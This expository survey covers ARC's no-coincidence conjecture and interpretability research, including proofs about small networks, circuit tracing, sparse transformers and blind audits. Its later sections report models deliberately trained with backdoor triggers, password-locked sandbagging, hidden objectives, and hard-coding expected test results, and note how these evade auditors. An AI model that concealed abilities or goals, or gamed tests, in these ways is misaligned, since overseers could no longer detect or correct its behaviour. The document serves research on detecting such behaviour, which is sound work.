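ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 after trying simpler settings, starting with counting triangles in a random network of points and lines. The corresponding statement turned out to be true, but only because triangles are too simple to allow complicated structure.

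The next attempt used ordinary circuits with one output bit, with "the output is always 1" as the surprising property. This failed for two reasons. Under some natural ways of sampling random circuits, most deep ones give the same output on every input, so the property isn't surprising. A verifier could also ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output is 1.

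ARC then tried circuits with $2n$ input bits and $n$ output bits that never output all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because an all-zero output can be too rare to find, but random circuits of this kind still don't behave like random functions, whereas random reversible circuits seem to. One commenter in the forum discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* pointed out that the choice of gates still matters, because circuits made only of Toffoli gates, a common reversible gate, always send all zeros to all zeros. None of these circuits has $P$, so the conjecture would be trivially true for them. ARC's example avoids this by drawing each gate from all $8!$ reversible gates on three bits.

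### Why 99% and not 100%

One input is enough to prove that a circuit lacks $P$, but proving that a circuit has $P$ means ruling out $2^{2n}$ inputs, and there may be no short way to do that.

If $V$ had to reject every circuit that lacks $P$, the advice string would be a short, checkable proof of $P$. Given any circuit $D$ with $n$ input bits and one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit that divides its input into three blocks of $n$ bits and flips the third block unless $D$ outputs 1 on the first. A third block of zeros stays zero only if $D$ outputs 1, so the new circuit has $P$ exactly when $D$ never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote states this condition backwards, but its conclusion is right.) Short proofs of $P$ would therefore give short proofs that a logical formula has no solution, which would mean NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think this is false.

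With 99%, $V$'s task is much easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC explained in the discussion that $V$ only has to detect some structure that makes a circuit non-random in a way that could lead to $P$. $V$ may accept a circuit just because its gate proportions are unusual, even if the circuit lacks $P$.

Some mistakes of this sort are unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. Only $2^n$ different cases matter, each with a chance of $2^{-n}$ of ending in zeros, so the circuit has $P$ with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. $V$ must accept the circuits that have $P$, but they may differ from the rest only by luck, so the untouched bits have to be enough for $V$ to accept.

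In March 2025, the forum post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* examined how much depends on the figure of 99%. Because lacking $P$ is NP-complete, an efficient translation $f$ turns any circuit that $V$ wrongly accepts into one that lacks $P$, and every other circuit into one that has it. A stricter verifier can be defined to accept $C$ if and only if $V$ accepts both $C$ and $f(C)$. It still accepts every circuit that has $P$, and it rejects a circuit $C$ that $V$ wrongly accepts whenever $V$ rejects $f(C)$.

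The post assumes that translations exist for which this happens at least a fixed share of the time. If the share is one half, seven rounds reduce the mistakes from 1% of circuits to less than 0.01%. The running time may grow exponentially as the permitted share of mistakes shrinks. Hilton found the stronger conjecture plausible if that running time is allowed, but saw no reason why the extra assumption should hold. The result therefore gives little reason to doubt the original conjecture.

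### Explanations that exist but nobody can find

An obfuscated program has a short explanation, consisting of its source and the random bits that scrambled it. It therefore doesn't refute the conjecture, even though it seems to be exactly the kind of circuit that nobody can explain. A verifier can rerun the obfuscator on the source with the same bits, check that the result matches the program gate by gate, and then study the source. Obfuscation never changes behaviour, so whatever is true of the source's outputs is also true of the program's.

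This argument assumes that the source has an explanation of its own. If Snoogle starts with a circuit that has $P$ for no reason anyone could write down, the source and the random bits explain only where the scrambled version came from. The argument also requires that the obfuscator produce reversible circuits and that a random circuit almost never match one of its outputs, since otherwise $V$ would accept too many random circuits.

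Finding the explanation is a separate problem. One of the obfuscated loan programs has a secret trigger and the other does not. If the bank knows the source code of the clean classifier, it needs only the random bits used in the obfuscation to show that an obfuscated copy has no trigger. It can repeat the obfuscation with those bits and check that the result matches the copy.

Recovering those bits means inverting the obfuscator. This is hard because, as explained earlier, a method that usually worked on clean programs would always fail on programs with a trigger, so it could be used to distinguish the two. If iO and one-way functions exist, then the explanation exists and the bank could check it quickly, but no efficient method can find it most of the time. An honest Snoogle could give the bank the explanation directly.

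Even a proof of the conjecture would not help the bank much here. The conjecture requires the verifier $V$ to reject most random circuits, but a backdoored loan program is not a random circuit. $V$ could accept any program that looks obfuscated, since such a program is obviously structured, without determining whether it contains a trigger.

For a network trained in the ordinary way, the closest equivalent to an obfuscated program's source code and random bits is the training record. But repeating the training explains less than repeating the obfuscation, because training doesn't start from a readable program whose properties carry over to the weights.

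ARC hopes to build an explanation during training so that it doesn't have to search for one afterwards. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan in which researchers would detect structure as training adds it to the model and turn it into advice for an algorithm that estimates how often the model will behave catastrophically. This could work even if the model never misbehaved in testing. ARC does not yet have the tools to carry out the plan.

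Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that some facts a network learns, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack", have no deeper explanation. A method that accepts such facts without explanation might also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" and miss a deceptive model.

A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything a network does as a computation, and to leave only facts about the data unexplained. For a network with a trillion parameters, it hopes to find a single explanation of about the same size that would help answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question might need extra advice about as long as the question itself. This target is clearer and more ambitious than the previous one.

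### Objections to the conjecture

Several commenters doubted that every surprising fact has a reason. One cited Gödel's theorem that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and Stephen Wolfram's view that the behaviour of many simple systems has no explanation shorter than the steps of running them. If an arbitrary program stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no further explanation.

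ARC's first reply is that advice doesn't have to be a proof, so long proofs are not counterexamples. Hilton added that the principle doesn't cover every odd fact. Ten bits can pick out one case from a list of 1,024, and a one-in-a-hundred event should happen in about ten of those cases by chance, so those ten need no explanation. $P$ is different because it is so unlikely that no circuit should have it by chance. This answers the example of the program that stops, but it doesn't show that a circuit with $P$ must have it for a reason short enough to write down.

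Another commenter asked why a circuit drawn at random from all those that have $P$ should have a short explanation, since nobody designed it. Neyman replied that ARC had tried this with small circuits, and that the structure responsible for $P$ was immediately obvious each time. It is unknown whether this holds for large circuits, and the experiments are only weak evidence that it does, because small circuits have little room for complicated structure.

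A third objection is that the explanation might be useless. A network could predict text well because it stores a compressed table of its training data, and a description of that table would count as an explanation. ARC accepts that its explanations would contain many such facts. The rest of ARC's plan determines whether the explanations would also reveal anything dangerous.

ARC writes that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction, unless the failure is due to a badly chosen statement of the conjecture. That would be a strong reaction to a disproof, because the first condition covers every circuit with $P$, however contrived. As with the NP-hardness results on finding circuits in networks, the counterexamples might be unlike anything that training produces.

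### Random networks that behave like random functions

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for a kind of random neural network to use instead. They need the network's outputs on different inputs to be nearly independent, because otherwise they can't calculate which properties would be surprising.

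They study very wide networks with Gaussian weights and no biases, scaled so that the typical size of the numbers stays the same from layer to layer. For two inputs, let $k$ be the correlation between the totals that a unit computes for each, taken over the random weights. One layer later the correlation is

$$k_{\text{next}}=c_0+c_1k+c_2k^2+\cdots,\qquad c_0=\frac{\mathbb E[\sigma(z)]^2}{\mathbb E[\sigma(z)^2]}$$

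where $\sigma$ is the activation function, $z$ is a standard Gaussian number, and the coefficients are at least zero and add up to 1. If $\sigma$ has a non-zero average, $c_0$ is positive, so even two unrelated inputs become correlated after one layer. If the average is zero and $\sigma$ is not linear, the correlation shrinks towards zero, eventually by a constant factor per layer.

The outputs are therefore nearly independent exactly when $\sigma$ is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. Tanh meets this condition. ReLU meets it only after $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4, is subtracted from its output. The table applies the formula to two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5.

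| Layer | ReLU | ReLU minus 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

A deep random ReLU network thus gives almost the same output for all inputs of the same length, which fits the bias towards simple functions described earlier. The result relies on an approximation for wide networks that drops small terms. It is also weaker than the result for random reversible circuits, because the remaining dependence between outputs shrinks only polynomially with the size of the network, not exponentially as it does for those circuits.

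Dunbar and Aaronson then state a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs and depth of order $\log n$. The property is that no input of $+1$s and $-1$s gives an output whose $n$ numbers are all negative. The verifier and the two conditions are the same as ARC's.

But this property isn't rare enough. Each of the $2^n$ inputs gives an all-negative output with probability $2^{-n}$, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of networks would have none, and no verifier could accept all of these networks while rejecting 99% of random networks. One fix is to check only half of the output numbers. A network would then have $2^{n/2}$ such inputs on average, and if the outputs were independent, the chance of having none would be about $e^{-2^{n/2}}$.

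Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about their conjecture. If ARC's conjecture is true, they would take that as evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. They would take its failure as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, but this goes too far, since the conjecture would fail even if each verifier missed only a few very unusual circuits. Their networks are also untrained, so neither answer would directly show what training produces.

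### Explanations that people can understand

ARC doesn't ask for explanations that people can read, because it thinks it's unsafe to assume that humans will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety. Most researchers who reverse-engineer networks do want explanations that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the assumption behind this goal the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*: humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new data. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this is true.

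They also require an explanation to be *faithful*, meaning that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. The source of an obfuscated program could therefore fail this test even though it predicts every output correctly.

Neither idea guarantees the other. An advice string of a trillion numbers could satisfy ARC's verifier and still be incomprehensible to a person. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism covers only what a network has learned in order to generalise. Snoogle's signature check was never learned from data, so the principle could hold for the loan classifier without giving any assurance about the backdoor.

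The principle is also harder to test than ARC's conjecture, which has a definite answer, because "human-understandable" depends on who is reading, how long they have and what tools they use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the principle by arguing that networks generalise by picking up regularities in the world, which make a short description possible. But a short description isn't always readable. They note that a compressed file is no easier to understand than the original.

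### The state of the conjecture in December 2026

Nobody has published a proof or a refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture. If NP = coNP, short proofs of $P$ always exist and the conjecture is true, so refuting it would prove NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP. The March 2025 post makes this point, although its author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

A counterexample would also be hard to exhibit. If someone described a family of circuits and proved that they all have $P$, that proof could serve as the advice for every circuit in the family. Neyman replied that this rules out only explicit counterexamples, since a proof could show that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying any such circuit.

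ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle the conjecture if it is true, because no proof could rule out the extremely small chance that some circuit has $P$ by luck. Researchers might still find a particular verifier that seems to work.

ARC has moved on to a related idea, the *matching sampling principle*. One can estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs and taking the mean. According to the principle, some "mechanistic" method does at least as well as this sampling, on average over random networks of a given design. A mechanistic method works from the weights and never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Researchers have no exact definition of "mechanistic", so they can't yet prove or refute the principle.

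They tried to get around this with a stronger claim that avoids the word. They conjectured that some estimator always has squared errors with a finite sum. This would make it slightly better than random sampling, where the squared error of the mean of $m$ samples is proportional to $1/m$, and the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots$ grows without limit. On December 4, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to one form of this conjecture, which they checked in the proof language Lean. The main form is very likely false too, though disproving it may require a hardness assumption.

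Hilton and colleagues consider the counterexample only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle, which it doesn't contradict. They had also found estimators that beat sampling in several cases, including one for the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. The refutation has even less bearing on the no-coincidence conjecture, which concerns whether structured circuits have explanations, not how quickly anyone can estimate the average output of random ones.

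## What has been recovered from trained networks

ARC's conjecture is about whether explanations exist. Other researchers have tested more directly whether ordinary training leaves readable structure, by looking for explanations in particular trained networks. They have had most success with small networks trained on mathematical tasks, where the right answer to every input is known.

### Modular addition and other groups

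In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the small modular-addition transformer described earlier. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), its Fourier method also relies on trigonometric identities. In effect, the network places the two numbers $a$ and $b$ on several dials that turn at different speeds $k$, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\sum_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

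where $p$ is the number at which addition wraps around. For a clock, with $p=12$ and $k=1$ alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. Adding a second dial with $k=5$ raises the right answer to 2 and leaves no other answer above 1.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda then tried to extend this account to other *groups*, which are sets of reversible operations that can be combined. One example is the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings and has to output the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other. Mathematicians can write such operations as matrices, so that combining two operations means multiplying their matrices. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that the network does this multiplication and converts the result back into an operation.

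Later that year, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues described a different mechanism for the same task. In their account, the neurons sort reorderings into blocks, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place, and the network combines this information. They also warned researchers to treat any proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly.

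Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. They proposed a third account that includes both observations, and tested it by turning it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly. The idealised network is symmetric, so one run is enough to check it on all 14,400 pairs of reorderings. The program then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the right answer leads by more than this limit in the idealised network, the real network must also be right.

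This program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, many of which departed from the proposed mechanism. A similar program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network, though Wu and colleagues point out that a wasteful proof can make a partly correct explanation look worthless.

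They also repeated an experiment in which Stander and colleagues had tested the coset account by altering parts of a network and observing the effect. The results went in the same direction on a network where the coset account can't be right. An explanation can therefore pass this common kind of test and still be wrong, even for a network with one hidden layer.

### Shorter proofs from better understanding

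Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of grading explanations by the proofs they make possible in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. Each has a single attention head, the component that sets how much weight each number gets. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, so the largest number gets most of the weight, and the head copies it to the output.

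Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this knowledge to different degrees. The table shows four of them.

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it tries all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| The division of the network into separate paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also the way attention depends on size | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
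| Also cheap approximations of two of the paths | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. It uses the fact that if one of these networks gives the right answer on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full list. A proof that ignored how the network works would have to check the other lists too.

The guarantees fall because a proof has to use the worst case for anything it doesn't calculate, not because the networks are less accurate than they seem. If two parts of the network each cause a small error, a short proof must allow for both errors reaching their maximum on the same input, even if that never happens. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became trivial.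 Networks that matched the simplified description more closely got better guarantees from proofs of the same length, so the guarantee partly measures how good the explanation is.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why small errors don't build up across layers. ARC concludes in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks, and prefers estimates that assume no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For the same transformers, such estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

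ARC measures an explanation by how much surprise remains, counted in bits. Its example is a circuit with eight inputs that always outputs "true". Without an explanation, the surprise is 256 bits, one for each possible combination of inputs. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three times out of four on random inputs, brings the total to about 107 bits. Noticing that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other leaves no surprise, and describing that pattern takes only 23 bits.

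This approach starts by assuming that a network has no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. That is a weakness for a bank worried about Snoogle, because the estimate will leave out a signature check until someone identifies it. ARC hopes to address this by building the explanation as the network is trained.

### Circuit tracing in language models

Nobody has explained a whole language model in this way. The most prominent current method, from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), trains a substitute for a model's multi-layer perceptrons, the layers that process each position in the text separately. The substitute consists of millions of *features*, of which only a hundred or so are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Copenhagen. For a given prompt, the method produces a graph of how the active features influence each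 other and the next word.

For an 18-layer model, the largest substitute chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50% of varied test prompts. These excluded the easiest cases, where the original was more than 80% confident, and those it got wrong. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add correction terms, called error nodes, that make the output match exactly. These nodes contain whatever the features fail to explain, and nobody can interpret them.

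Two scores measure how much the features leave unexplained. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output through features alone. The *completeness score* gives partial credit by averaging the share of each important node's input that does not come from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 on one example prompt.

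Later figures are similar or somewhat better, but they come from different models, so they can't show a trend. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. In November, the best of four designs in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reached a replacement score of 0.62 and a completeness score of 0.90.

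High scores for these graphs don't guarantee that the substitute works by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still cites the 50% figure. The match can be much closer on narrow sets of prompts, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many features in substitutes of this general kind are "neurons in disguise", and that these substitutes change the whole model's predictions substantially more than simplified versions built from the original neurons do.

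The method still reveals real mechanisms. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the rough size of the sum, while others compute its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. This is messier than the small network's single formula. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled many features when they had only examples from ordinary text, and found the mistakes because they could check all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They can't check every relevant input for features related to refusing a request, for instance.

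The graphs also leave out how the model selects which earlier words to attend to. When asked to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, the model answers "B", and the graph traces this to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It doesn't show how the model identified B as the correct answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) adds attention to the graphs, but the circuits this reveals are rarely simple.

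One behaviour may also have several mechanisms. Interpretability researchers often use a task in which a model has to work out which of two named people receives something. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced how three models do this task and found no single circuit, because the mechanism changed with the structure of the prompt. The changes were systematic, so it is still possible to describe how the models do the task, but the description has to cover several cases.

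### Transformers with few connections

Another approach is to train models that are easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) gradually set weights to exactly zero during training, until most were zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every unit outside it at its average value.

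These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. The one for closing a string has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Deleting the circuit from the network ruined performance on the task.

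Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the signal, and the model did start closing nested lists wrongly, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a plausible label on a neuron, because the explanation correctly predicted behavior that had not been used to develop it.

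Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The researchers don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones.

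Researchers have since interpreted individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. Gao and colleagues tried to extend the interpretability of sparse models to ordinary ones by training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary model layer by layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back to the ordinary model, the ordinary model switched quotation marks. A second test of this kind had a weaker effect.

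### Blind audits

Blind audits test whether these methods would reveal a behaviour that someone has hidden. One team trains the behaviour into a model, and another tries to find it without being told what it is.

In the first prominent auditing experiment, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a language model had a hidden objective of exploiting its reward system. The successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

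A later audit went much worse. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors can recognise models that conceal their abilities. A red team trained five models and tried to make them hard to classify. Two of them were concealing abilities, and underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A team of three or four auditors first had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their activations. They classified only one model correctly, because they missed one of the two that were concealing abilities and wrongly flagged the three that were not. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models further, they classified two correctly, when random guessing would have got two or three.

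Further training on a single correct worked example restored the full ability of both underperforming models. But further training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Repairing a model was therefore easier than showing that it needed repair, as with the backdoor defences described earlier.

Five models are too few to estimate a success rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit many times. They trained each of 56 models to show one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if at least one guess was right.

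With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, and needed no access to the suspect model's internals. Tools that read or altered internal activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

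Part of the problem was that the agent used its evidence badly. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool based on *sparse autoencoders*, which also break activations into features, pointed to features for competitive-programming formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than today's best models, so a stronger model might do better with the same tools.

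It is hard to tell how these success rates would carry over to other models. Such narrow training can leave obvious traces, which may make the behaviours easier to find than ones that develop gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results can vary significantly with the training method, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

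### The dispute over progress

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should assume mechanistic interpretability will fail. Large models, like the weather or the brain, are complex systems whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can absorb perhaps a paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. Any summary must also omit unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

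Some attempts to interpret trained networks have had disappointing results. Some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave nearly the same result after researchers replaced the weights in some of the network's layers with random values. A months-long study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla identified a group of components used for one task, but they worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

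The argument about size counts against explanations that fit in a paragraph, but many researchers don't expect those. Engineers understand operating systems without holding all the code in their heads, and ARC accepts explanations as large as the network itself. With explanations that large, however, software would have to do much of the understanding. Gao and colleagues expect to need such automation for complex behaviours, and they concede that more capable models may work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

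Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases is harder to answer, and the compact proofs support it, since shorter proofs covered fewer inputs. Their verdict that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" looks too harsh after the work on sparse models, which produced explanations that correctly predicted new failures, but it is more accurate for practical auditing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method based on sparse autoencoders in which the circuits that researchers actually interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model. In AuditBench, the best tools did not use the model's internals.

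Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons and use them to control the model than trace circuits. The audits don't show that this works better. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty reduced the agent's success to 22.3%, partly because it produced false confessions. Another kind of steering was among the better white-box tools. In the sandbagging audit, detectors trained on activation patterns correctly flagged one underperforming model but also raised false alarms.

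### Mechanisms that stay switched off

Even a much better version of circuit tracing could miss Snoogle's backdoor, because the graphs show only features that are active on the prompt under study. A signature check stays inactive unless an application has a valid signature, so the graphs for a million past applications could all have perfect scores and still omit the check. The permanent connections between features would include it if the substitute had learned it, but Ameisen and colleagues found these connections hard to read because many of them are meaningless interference.

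As described earlier, a search for small circuits can miss a backdoor, because a circuit can perform a known task without including it. A bank could reasonably prefer to use the small circuit, but describing that circuit would not reveal what the full network can do. Gao and colleagues think their list-nesting circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task, and an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no such examples.

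Even if a trigger were found, the tools might work poorly on it. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model processed a request for malicious software that was disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent computation the substitute model fails to reproduce. The substitute model had learned from ordinary text, and a trigger may differ from that text as much as the scrambled words did.

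A complete proof would not have this gap. If a program like the one Wu and colleagues wrote guarantees 100% accuracy, no input produces a wrong answer, planted or not. Such a proof needs a definition of the right answer for every input, which exists for reordering five objects but not for granting loans. A guarantee below 100% leaves room for a backdoor, since one input is enough to trigger it. The second proof in the table guarantees 95.3%, which leaves about 790,000 inputs uncertified.

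Nobody had tried to hide anything in the networks that learned to add or to close quotation marks, so success in reading them is weak evidence that researchers could read a network whose maker wants to stop them. Training pressure can also make a model's internals harder to read. The red team in the sandbagging audit used ordinary fine-tuning and no cryptography, and the auditors still misjudged three of five models.
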